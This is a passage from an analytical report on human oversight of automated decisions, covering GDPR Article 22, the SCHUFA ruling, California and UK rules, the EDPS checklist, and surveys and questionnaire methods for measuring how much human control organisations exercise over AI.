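The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to many of the same decisions since 2018. Its Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, which can include being refused a loan. The National Law Review notes exceptions, for example where the person consents or a contract makes the processing necessary. In those two cases the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

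*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the prohibition applies whether or not anyone complains. But it covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a word that *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes as a long-standing concern. If any human involvement were enough to exempt a decision, a bank could escape the prohibition by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal.

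The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends the score to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the resulting dispute to the Court of Justice. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision about her, because any harm came from the lender's independent choice.

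The Court rejected this argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that the ruling depended on, that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to refusal. The Court took this finding from the Wiesbaden court's account of the facts and did not measure it itself. The privacy lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22.

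The judgment makes the lender's behaviour legally important, but it sets no percentage at which a lender begins to draw strongly on a score. The relevant percentage is the share of low-scoring applicants whom the lender refuses, rather than its overall rate of agreement with the score. A lender might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and also turn down many applicants with high scores, for instance because they ask for too much money. Its overall agreement rate would then look moderate, even though a low score almost always led to refusal.

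A high rate of agreement does not prove that people follow a score uncritically. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. If a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect overseer would agree with it in 95% of cases. Someone who overrode one case in twenty at random would agree just as often but catch only about 5% of the errors. An auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong to tell these two overseers apart.

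In the meantime, the EDPS recommends a precaution for cases where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations: the deployer should presume that the system is acting autonomously and apply effective oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to assess the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers formally decided what happened to each suspect but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements.

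### Meaningful human involvement in the UK and California

The UK and California have both tried to define how much human involvement is enough. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22, so a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do, but it lets the government specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful. It also permits more solely automated decisions than the EU does, subject to safeguards such as the right to human intervention, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

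California's rules contain a more specific test. The California Privacy Protection Agency records that the regulations received approval on 22 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The duties on automated decision-making technology start a year later, on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three things a human reviewer must do for their involvement to count:

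- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The second requirement is the most demanding, because it concerns what the reviewer does in each case. A loan officer who approved scores without opening the files would not meet it, even with full authority and good training. A regulator could look for evidence of review in how long the officer spent on each file and which documents they opened, and could check authority by seeing whether the officer's overrides stand. However, this officer could read every file carefully, miss every error and still meet all three requirements.

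Earlier drafts would have covered more systems. According to the National Law Review, the agency's 2023 proposal included any system that facilitated a human decision "in whole or in part". A 2024 version narrowed this to systems that replaced human decisions or were a "key factor" in them, which would probably have covered a lender that relied on scores as heavily as the lenders in the SCHUFA case did. The agency dropped the "key factor" wording after broad criticism, and the final rules do not apply if a reviewer meets the three requirements.

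Under the AI Act, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) accordingly tells companies that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a human reviewer does not change the purpose for which a company intends a system.

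Suppose a loan officer reads each file, understands the score and sometimes decides against it. California's rules on automated decisions would not cover the system. Under UK law, the officer's involvement would probably count as meaningful. Under the GDPR, the lender would have a good case that its decisions are not solely automated, although the agency that supplied the score might still have to defend its own position if the lender relied heavily on it. But under the AI Act, the credit model would still be high-risk, and the lender's duties would include organising the officer's work properly.

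### The EDPS checklist as a measuring instrument

None of these laws specifies how to measure an overseer's performance. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, comes closer. It is meant for EU institutions that want to assess their own arrangements. Much of it concerns whether something exists, such as a training course, an escalation procedure or an easily accessible override button, but other items would produce numbers.

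| Checklist item | What it can measure | What a bank would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | The overseer's hit rate | Outputs that it knows to be wrong |
| Override frequency | How often overseers reverse outputs | Evidence of which reversals were right |
| Maximum workload per shift | The upper limit on cases | Evidence that the limit leaves enough time |
| Injected test anomalies | Accuracy and speed on planted errors | Planted errors that resemble real ones |
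| Sampling of decision logs | The quality of past decisions | Independent review of a large enough sample |

Override frequency is probably the easiest of these to collect and the easiest to misread. Two officers can make the same number of overrides and leave very different numbers of errors. In the earlier loan example, the less accurate officer made 68 overrides and left 58 errors. An officer who corrected all 50 of the model's errors and wrongly reversed 18 sound decisions would also make 68 overrides, but would leave only 18 errors.

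Injected anomalies, or planted errors, supply some of the missing information. Airport security uses them in Threat Image Projection, which, according to the EDPS, shows X-ray screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and gives them immediate feedback. A bank could add invented applications with wrong scores to the officer's queue and remove them before any money moved. The checklist recommends such exercises only where they do not harm the operator's performance or affect real people.

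A bank would need many planted errors to get a precise result. If an officer catches 12 out of 20, the estimated hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 36–81%. If the officer catches 120 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 53–67%. Most banks could collect 200 results only by testing over a long period or by pooling results from several officers, which would hide differences between them.

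Log sampling can show how often the model is wrong if an independent reviewer reassesses the sampled cases. The checklist gives a 10% sample as an example and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. A sample of that size may be too small for rare errors. If an officer misses 20 wrong scores in 1,000 decisions, a random 10% sample will contain two of them on average and has about a 12% chance of containing none.

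Sampling also comes too late to prevent harm in the cases it covers, and it does not protect people whose cases nobody selects. The EDPS therefore suggests reviewing more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample can reveal differences between groups. An auditor who oversamples doubtful cases has to correct for this when estimating the overall error rate, or the estimate will be too high.

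Together, these measures can reveal a quantity that the checklist does not name, the false override rate. With p for the AI's error rate and h for the hit rate, as before, and v for the share of all outputs that the officer overrides,

false override rate = (v − p × h) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose log sampling gives a model error rate of 5%, planted errors give a hit rate of 60%, and the records show overrides in 6.8% of cases. The false override rate is then (0.068 − 0.03) ÷ 0.95, or 4%. This is above this officer's break-even rate of 3.2%, so the review would be adding errors on balance. Uncertainty in each estimate carries over into the result, and the method assumes that officers catch planted and real errors equally often.

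The workload item requires a maximum number of cases per shift but does not say what the maximum should be, so a bank could meet the requirement with a limit of 300 files a day. The EDPS states in its disclaimer that the checklist can help organisations find gaps and account for what they do, but is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool".

The EDPS also warns against using overseers to make up for a poor system. The EDPS considers a system deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and wants such a system kept out of use until it is fixed. The earlier loan figures support this. Review cut a very inaccurate model's errors from 200 per 1,000 to 112, but an unreviewed model that made only 50 errors per 1,000 would still do much better.

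Frequent intervention alone is therefore not evidence of good control. It may come from a careful overseer, a suspicious one or a bad model. It may also be part of the design, as when German banks send every yellow signal to an analyst. The EDPS also recommends that systems hand unusual cases to people, so its warning seems to apply to systems that keep producing wrong outputs for overseers to correct.

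### Checklists, trials and unfinished standards

Regulators could test compliance by checklist or by trials with human overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives a sample checklist that turns Article 14 into statements for an auditor to confirm, for example that the system has a stop button or that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. An auditor could confirm the second statement from a signed training record.

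A trial would test for the bias directly. Loan officers could assess some files with correct scores, some with wrong scores and some with none, and the testers would see whether a wrong score made the officers more likely to reach the wrong decision. Trials can also compare different explanations, training courses or shift lengths.

The main objection to trials is the resources they require. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a new screen layout raises the hit rate from 40% to 60%. By the usual statistical conventions, separate groups of officers would have to review about 97 wrong scores under each layout. If 5% of scores are wrong, each group would have to review nearly 2,000 files. The bank could reduce that number by planting more errors, but officers who see errors more often may become more alert than they are in ordinary work. Langer and colleagues add that trials need specialist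 staff, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a trial when the software or the staff change.

Checklists risk approving nominal oversight, and Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist also has no natural end, since an auditor could ask about ever more specific skills or working conditions. Some goals are difficult to test by either method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, so anyone running a trial that counts "unfair" decisions must first choose one.

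They suggest using a trial where a checklist gives an unclear result. The EDPS's injected anomalies could offer another compromise, because they act as a small trial that continues during normal work. A regulator could require an organisation to show the results of such tests, not just state that it runs them. This would be cheaper than a separate study and harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, although organisations would have an incentive to plant easy errors.

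Technical standards could settle some of these questions by defining an adequate test. In spring 2025, according to Langer and colleagues, an international standard on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105) was still a committee draft, and the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were still developing their Trustworthiness Framework. More than a year later, in the preamble to their regulation, the European Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing standards as one reason the AI Act had become more burdensome than expected.

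Official guidance on the AI Act is also incomplete. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance on compliance duties will follow. The Omnibus requires this guidance to cover Articles 14 and 26, among other provisions. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, based on the June 2024 text of the Act.

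Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept explanations that an organisation constructs afterwards. They also expect the uncertainty to deter small businesses without a compliance department from using AI.

### What a legal duty shows about the driver argument

The driver argument is about the control that organisations actually exercise over AI decisions. Article 14 is good evidence that lawmakers require such control to be possible, and Article 26 that they require organisations to assign people to it, but neither is evidence that anyone exercises it. For the legal duty to lead to a corrected loan decision, for example, a bank has to appoint an officer and give them enough time, and the officer has to read the file, recognise the error and act.

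The laws also give organisations different reasons to involve people. A Californian lender can add a reviewer to avoid the rules on automated decisions, or do without one and comply with them. Adding a reviewer might give that person real control over decisions, or might only let the lender label the process as human-reviewed. Under the AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign an overseer and gains no exemption by doing so. A study that combines these different incentives into one measure of "compliance pressure" could miss effects that differ from law to law.

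Ethical concerns and compliance are hard to separate here too. Article 14 exists partly because lawmakers worried about harm to fundamental rights, but a bank may follow it only to avoid a penalty. Ethical concerns would then have increased control at the bank even if nobody there shared them.

If a European bank reports a high level of human control over its credit model in 2026, Article 14 cannot have required it, because the article does not apply to such models until 2027. The bank may be preparing for that date, complying with the GDPR or banking rules, or still employing the loan officers it had before it adopted AI.

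The staggered start dates will make better evidence possible. From December 2027, researchers could compare credit models that fall under the Act with older ones that do not, before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect because banks can keep a model outside the Act by delaying its redesign. Researchers would also need to compare hit rates and false override rates, because counting newly appointed overseers would measure only whether banks had filled the posts.

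## Surveys of how much oversight organisations report

In recent surveys, the share of respondents who report that AI can act without human approval ranges from 2% to more than half. Much of this range comes from differences in who answered and what the question counted. All of the figures measure reported oversight, and people who report careful checking may still miss errors.

### Official and academic surveys

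Official business surveys usually cover whether businesses use AI, but rarely whether anyone checks it. According to the ONS, the UK's statistics office, the US Business Trends and Outlook Survey collects data on AI use and its effects on production and labour, while the EU's statistics office measures adoption.

The OECD surveyed companies about AI with the consulting firm BCG and the business school INSEAD. The questionnaire, printed in the OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms*, has 19 main questions, and none asks about human review of AI output. The closest ones ask whether the company favours regulation that makes clear who is accountable for AI, and whether it knows that regulators are considering safety certificates. Another asks how strongly the company agrees or disagrees that certain criteria, such as keeping a full record of the AI's decisions, are "important",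 but not whether it keeps such records.

For its *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had contractors telephone 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and speak to the person responsible for technology. The contractors asked the 700 businesses that used AI how much human oversight they applied to its outputs or decisions. Of these, 67% reported "significant input or checking", 17% "some", 10% "a little" and 2% none. The rest said that it varied or that they did not know.

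This is probably the best general figure, because DSIT weighted the sample to match UK businesses by size and sector and had no product to sell. But the answers are vague. "Significant" could mean that someone reads every output or that someone spends a long time on a few. "Input" could include typing the instructions, which is not oversight. The published report also prints a different question under the results, so readers cannot see exactly what the interviewers asked.

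Most of the AI in the DSIT survey was not used to make decisions about people. Among the businesses that used AI, 85% used it to process or generate text, and only 21% used machine learning. One business said a member of staff proofread blog posts written by ChatGPT. That is a sensible check, but it is weak evidence of how a bank reviews credit scores.

DSIT's contractors also interviewed 100 businesses in more depth. Most of those using AI said someone always reviewed its outputs, but usually this was just the person who had asked for them. Only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. If both chose "significant", the telephone survey would count a company with a set procedure the same as one that relied on its staff to be careful.

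Only 9% of the businesses that the contractors called completed an interview, mainly because the callers never reached the right person at many of them. DSIT also acknowledges that asking the head of technology misses AI that staff use without permission. This probably makes oversight look more common than it is, because a company can hardly review AI use it doesn't know about.

Other official surveys measure the arrangements for oversight. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Nearly 90% said their company had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or an ethics officer. Yet 28% of managers who used the software said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. The brief does not report how often managers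 reversed such decisions.

Academic surveys often ask about opinions. Müller, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Seven deadly sins in artificial intelligence for digital medicine*, asked 914 people from 143 countries to rate seven statements on a five-point scale from "fully agree" to "fully disagree". Of the respondents, 84.9% fully agreed that relying on AI without enough validation can lead to harmful decisions. The figure does not show how many respondents validate the AI they use. Some also complained that the wording led them towards agreeing.

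### Industry surveys

Industry surveys ask more directly about review and approval, but the sponsors usually sell something related to the answer. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, had the research firm Centiment survey 518 US executives in July 2026. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports how they described their companies:

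- 26% said that people approve every AI-powered action that is feasible to review manually
- 29% said that people approve most actions
- 30% said that AI has autonomy on most tasks and people intervene only in high-stakes actions
- 15% said that AI-powered tasks run without human approval

The 45% in the headline combines the last two groups. Zapier could equally have used the 85% who reported some human approval. It sells a feature that pauses automated work until a person approves it, and the headline it chose suits that product. The first answer is less strict than it sounds, because a company that thinks it feasible to review one action in ten could choose it.

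Zapier surveyed only companies with a written AI governance policy, so its results cannot show whether having a policy goes with more oversight. Of the executives surveyed, 66% said their companies base AI approval rules on regulatory or compliance requirements. This suggests that compliance affects where companies put their checks, but not necessarily how many they have.

The survey also found that 38% of executives had seen their company suffer after using AI without human review. Of these, 49% thought their workplace now had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of executives at companies without such problems. Gillespie suggests that heavy oversight may lead to rubber-stamping, or that watchful companies may notice more failures. Companies may also have added oversight after something went wrong. Surveying each company only once cannot separate these explanations.

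For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software, surveyed 1,540 cybersecurity professionals online in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Many work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. When asked about the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today", 14% said that AI could act independently, including by taking some remedial action, such as isolating an infected computer. Another 70% said that AI could act with human approval, and 13% said that it only made recommendations.

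Darktrace later reported the 14% in reverse, saying that 86% do not allow even small remedial actions without human oversight. That 86% includes the 13% whose AI never acts, the 2% whose AI has no role in decisions and the 1% who were not sure. Darktrace advertises software that isolates and stops attacks, so it has an interest in portraying the need for approval as a barrier that better AI could remove. In the same survey, 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its outputs became easier to explain, although 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning.

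The highest figures for autonomy come from a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers in several regions, at companies with annual revenue above $500 million (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). For each of five types of AI, between 54% and 59% said the systems their teams used could act on their own. Pogorelec's article does not name a sponsor, but it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy that would benefit if companies redesigned their business around AI.

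### Why the headline figures differ

The figures in the table count different things, though each could be described as the share of organisations that let AI act alone. The first comes from a 2026 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that about 100 firms completed the survey and that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents. The 32% comes from Kai's report on how organisations deal with security flaws, which Campus Technology covers in *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026).

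| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, in 凤凰网 | UK financial firms | Firms that give AI agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% |
| Darktrace | Security staff | AI that can take some remedial action alone | 14% |
| Zapier, in Gillespie | US executives at companies with an AI policy | AI-powered tasks that run without human approval | 15% |
| Kai, in Campus Technology | Organisations managing security flaws | Automated fixes without human approval | 32% |
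| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | Decision-makers at large companies | AI that acts within set rules without routine review, or completes processes without approval | 54–59% |

The Vanson Bourne figure is high partly because it combines the answers for systems that act within set rules, which may still have an overseer on the loop, and systems that complete a whole process without approval, which may have none. Zapier's 45% is a closer match than its 15% because it also includes companies where people step in only sometimes.

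Survey answers also depend on the stakes of the task. In Zapier's survey, 79% of executives would accept AI updating a customer record without telling them first, but only 60% would accept it approving a budget item under $1,000. If a company's AI makes 100 loan decisions and sends 900 calendar invitations, and staff review every loan decision but no invitations, the company could truthfully report that it reviews all high-stakes outputs or that it reviews 10% of outputs.

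Some surveys use "oversight" to mean something other than reviewing outputs. EY (2026), which sells auditing and consulting services, polled 500 leaders of US technology businesses in February 2026. The leaders reported that 52% of department-level AI projects operated without formal approval or oversight. Oversight here means authorising the project. A department could use a credit model without permission and still check every score, or get permission and check none.

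A survey question can also ask about two things at once. In a survey of more than 750 UK IT decision-makers by SAP Engagement Cloud, a product of the software company SAP, 79% said that AI assistants had raised productivity without reducing human control. *UK firms embed AI in workflows but keep human control* (Salivio, 2026) presents this as evidence that oversight remains firmly in place. But respondents who disagreed might have seen no gain in productivity, a loss of control, or both. SAP also has a reason to want its customers to believe that AI assistants can raise productivity without reducing human control.

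Attitudes and practice can differ within a company. In a separate survey of 548 US executives, Zapier found that nearly four in five said their employees bypassed AI governance processes to get things done faster. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of respondents believed their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. This is compatible with DSIT's finding that 67% of businesses do significant checking, because a business may check some uses of AI more than others. For example, a bank could review every credit score while some of its staff send AI-written emails without reading them first.

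### Executives and operators

Darktrace's breakdown by role is the best evidence that answers depend on who gives them. A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive in charge of security, while threat analysts investigate individual alerts.

| AI autonomy in the SOC | All | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts independently, including some remedial action | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
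| Acts with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| No role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

CISOs were twice as likely as analysts to say that AI could act independently, while analysts were about five times as likely as CISOs to say that it only made recommendations. If the analysts are right, many executives believe that their staff are approving AI actions when the staff are doing the work themselves.

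Chance alone is unlikely to explain these gaps. Darktrace reports that 29% of respondents were senior executives and 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders, which would be roughly 450 and 120 people. If both groups are treated as random samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 15 points for the 9-point gap in independent action and about 14 to 30 points for the 22-point gap in "only recommends". These figures are approximate, since the reported shares for all roles add up to 112%, perhaps because some people chose more than one role.

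Darktrace concludes that executives overestimate how advanced their systems are and that practitioners have a more realistic view. This is plausible because analysts use the tools every day. But the survey did not compare CISOs and analysts at the same organisations, so the CISOs may have come from companies with more autonomous AI. Analysts may also see only some of the tools that a CISO is responsible for. The question was also about what AI "can" do, which a CISO might read as what company policy allows and an analyst as what usually happens.

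The mix of roles also affects the headline figure. Darktrace's sample consisted mostly of leaders. With equal numbers from the four groups in the table, about 17% would have said that AI only made recommendations, instead of 13%. Most of the other industry surveys covered only executives and managers, so they do not show whether staff would agree. Zapier's *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report* covered both leaders and practitioners, and found that practitioners were three times as likely as leaders to say that governance almost always blocks AI projects.

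### Comparing figures over time

Figures from different years are comparable only if they count the same thing and come from similar respondents. The Bank of England's surveys meet this standard for AI use. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024.

The 2024 and 2026 figures for autonomy are not comparable, although both are 2%. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 2% of AI *use cases* were fully autonomous in the 2024 survey of 118 firms. In 2026, 2% of *firms* gave AI agents a high degree of autonomy. If 100 firms each had ten uses for AI and 2% of those uses were autonomous, the 20 autonomous uses could belong to as few as two firms or as many as 20. The share of firms with an autonomous system could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

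The 2026 figure is also imprecise. Two per cent of about 100 firms is two firms, and a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7%. Even if the next survey repeated the question and found 5%, the rise could be due to chance.

Surveys of algorithmic management, the use of software to help manage workers, have the same problem with units. A study by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites one survey in which algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers and another in which 14.5% of firms used it. Both figures could be right, because a large employer counts as one firm but may have thousands of workers.

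Darktrace's 14% from late 2025 and Kai's 32%, reported in August 2026, don't show that automatic fixes more than doubled in under a year. Kai counted automated fixes for known security flaws, which may include simple scripts that involve no AI. Two other Zapier results can't serve as a baseline for the 15% from July 2026, because one is about time and the other about beliefs. In late 2025, Zapier surveyed 1,100 US employees who used AI and found that workers spent 4.5 hours a week cleaning up AI mistakes. Its report *The future of AI transformation in 2026*, based on 200 technology leaders in the US, Canada and Europe, found that only 2% believed every workflow could eventually run without people.

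DSIT's 67% could become a baseline if the department asked the same question again, but a change in the figure might reflect different uses of AI. In 2025 only 7% of businesses with AI used agents. If companies checked 90% of AI-written drafts and 40% of agents' actions, and agents' share of the output grew from 10% to 50%, the share of all output checked would fall from 85% to 65%, even though both checking rates had stayed the same.

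Surveys of AI users also leave out companies whose concerns stopped them from adopting AI. In DSIT's survey, 22% of all businesses named ethical concerns as a barrier to adoption, and 80% of those called the barrier significant. The most worried companies may therefore have no AI to oversee, which would weaken any link between concern and control among the companies that remain. Statistical models of that link have the same selection problem if they include only companies that have adopted AI. But DSIT also found that some businesses responded to barriers by keeping rigorous human oversight, as the driver argument predicts.

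### Questions a better survey would ask

A more useful survey would ask about one named system over a fixed period, such as a bank's credit model in the past month. It would replace words like "significant" with numbers and cover at least five points:

1. What percentage of the system's outputs did a person examine before they took effect, and what percentage of the high-stakes ones?
2. What was that person's job, and had they been trained to assess this kind of output?
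3. How many minutes did they spend on a typical output?
4. Could they change or stop the result without anyone else's permission?
5. How many of the outputs they examined did they change, and how many of those changes did someone later confirm or reverse?

The answers are most useful together. Suppose two banks each receive 300 applications a day and have one officer who spends seven and a half hours reviewing the results. At the first bank, the officer examines all 300 for 90 seconds each. At the second, the officer examines the 60 riskiest for seven and a half minutes each. Both banks might report "significant checking" to DSIT. The first would appear to have five times as much oversight as the second if judged only by the first question, and a fifth as much if judged only by the third.

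The question about power would identify officers who review files but cannot change the result. The number of changes would then show whether officers use the power they have, but not how many errors they missed.

Researchers should ask the officer and the executive in charge the same questions about the same system and month. If the executive said that the officer examined every file and the officer said half, the difference could not be due to the two working at different companies, as it might be in Darktrace's survey. For a sample of banks, researchers could also check both answers against the system's logs.

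## Questionnaire studies linking ethical, security and compliance concerns to human control

Researchers often use questionnaires to test whether ethical, security and compliance concerns lead to more human control. They ask managers how concerned they are about ethics and security, how much compliance pressure they face and how much control people have over AI decisions, then check whether the answers are correlated. A positive correlation is consistent with this explanation, but it would also appear if reviewers uncovered problems that made managers more concerned, or if large firms scored higher on all the measures. Many published studies treat human oversight mainly as a cause of trust in AI, so they do not test whether these concerns increase it.

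### How a questionnaire measures human control

"Level of human control" is a construct, which means that nobody can observe it directly and researchers measure it through several questions. An invented questionnaire for bank managers might measure "human oversight and intervention" with four statements, or items:

- A person reviews the AI system's credit scores before they affect an applicant.
- Reviewers have enough time to examine the files behind the scores.
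- Reviewers can change a decision without asking for permission.
- Reviewers intervene when a score looks wrong.

Managers rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher averages the ratings. A manager who answers 5, 3, 4 and 4 gets a score of 4.

Averaging makes sense only if the items measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items (k) and their average correlation (r). When all items vary equally,

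alpha = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Four items that correlate 0.50 on average have an alpha of 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.80. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses the common labels of "good" for values from 0.8 to 0.9 and "questionable" for values from 0.6 to 0.7.

A high alpha shows that answers to the items correlate with each other, but the items could still measure the wrong thing. For example, four rewordings of "a person reviews the scores" might have pairwise correlations of 0.80 and an "excellent" alpha of 0.94 without covering the reviewer's time or authority.

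A low alpha can show that a scale's items measure different things. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users about four kinds of oversight, with one item for each. The item on checking was "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The others were about asking for a better answer, telling the chatbot it is wrong and approving its actions in advance. Alpha was 0.68, which implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.35. Checking had almost no correlation with feeling in control of the chatbot (0.06), whereas correcting the chatbot had a modest one (0.30). Combining checking and correcting into one "human control" score would hide this difference.

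Researchers also test a scale's validity. Patnaik, Gnankob and Nanda (2026), in *Governing algorithms, empowering people*, measured "human-in-the-loop presence" in personnel management with four items. Each item's loading, which indicates how closely the item follows the construct, was between 0.78 and 0.81. The average of the squared loadings was 0.63, so the construct accounted for 63% of the variation in the answers, above the usual minimum of 50%. The square root of that figure, 0.79, was higher than the construct's correlation with any other construct in the study, which suggests that respondents distinguished human involvement from related ideas such as fairness.

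These tests use only the respondents' answers, which nobody compares with a record of interventions. A scale could therefore pass all of them even if every manager exaggerated how often reviewers intervene.

### A worked example

Suppose one manager at each of 300 banks completes the questionnaire. Reported human control correlates 0.50 with ethical and security concern and 0.55 with compliance pressure, and concern and compliance pressure correlate 0.60 with each other.

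Because the two predictors overlap, their correlations with control partly count the same thing twice. Standardised path coefficients separate them. Each one estimates how many standard deviations higher control is when one predictor is a standard deviation higher and the other stays the same:

- concern: (0.50 − 0.55 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60²) = 0.27
- compliance pressure: (0.55 − 0.50 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60²) = 0.39

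Concern and compliance together explain 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.39 × 0.55, or 35%, of the variance in human control. With 300 banks, both coefficients would be statistically significant, and a researcher might report that concern and compliance "drive" human control.

Published studies mostly use structural equation models, which estimate several such equations together and can correct for unreliable scales. For example, if two scales each have a reliability of 0.80 and their scores correlate at 0.40, the estimated correlation between the constructs is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.50.

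#### Removing a shared response tendency

Some people agree with almost any statement, and others want to make their employer look responsible. Either habit raises the correlations between all the scales, a problem known as common-method bias. One remedy is to add a marker variable, which is a question that should have nothing to do with the topic, such as how much the manager likes the office canteen. If it correlates 0.20 with the other scales, the researcher treats 0.20 as the shared tendency and adjusts each correlation:

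adjusted correlation = (observed correlation − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20)

The correlations of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 become 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.50. Putting these into the same formulas lowers both coefficients. The table shows the results, along with those for a tendency twice as strong.

| Shared tendency removed | Coefficient for concern | Coefficient for compliance pressure | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
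| None | 0.27 | 0.39 | 35% |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 22% |
| 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 7% |

The correction assumes that the marker question measures the same tendency that biases the other answers. Answers to a question about the canteen might show which managers agree with everything, but not which ones want to impress a regulator. Managers trying to impress a regulator could overstate both their compliance efforts and their control over AI, and the correction would leave most of that bias in place.

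#### Reversing the arrows

The same data fit the opposite explanation equally well, in which human control causes both concern and compliance pressure. For example, a bank might appoint reviewers who find discriminatory refusals, making managers more worried about ethics and more aware of the rules. The coefficients from control would then equal the correlations, 0.50 and 0.55.

If only control linked concern and compliance pressure, their correlation would be 0.50 × 0.55, or 0.275. Their correlation is 0.60, so the other 0.325 must come from something else, such as a recent scandal that raised both. The original model leaves the whole 0.60 unexplained, so this gap is not a reason to reject the reversed model in its favor.

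Both models have three numbers to estimate and three correlations to match, so they reproduce the data perfectly. Larger models can fail to fit, which rules out some explanations. But a good fit cannot show that the arrows point the right way if a model with different arrows would fit equally well.

### Studies that treat oversight as a cause

Researchers have several reasons to study oversight as a source of trust. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that people may trust AI more if they believe a human can prevent bad outcomes, and that they often credit humans with more empathy and a better understanding of individual circumstances than AI. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* notes that creating public trust in AI was an overarching aim of the proposed AI Act.

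#### Procurement

*Trust by design in AI-augmented procurement systems* (Mejri and Skhiri, 2026) reports a survey of 238 professionals in the EU and Southeast Asia who had experience with AI-supported purchasing. The AI might suggest a price or draft a contract clause, but people made the final decision. Respondents used five-point scales to rate the system's explanations, the visibility of ethical governance, the system's "human-in-the-loop relational design" and their trust in the system.

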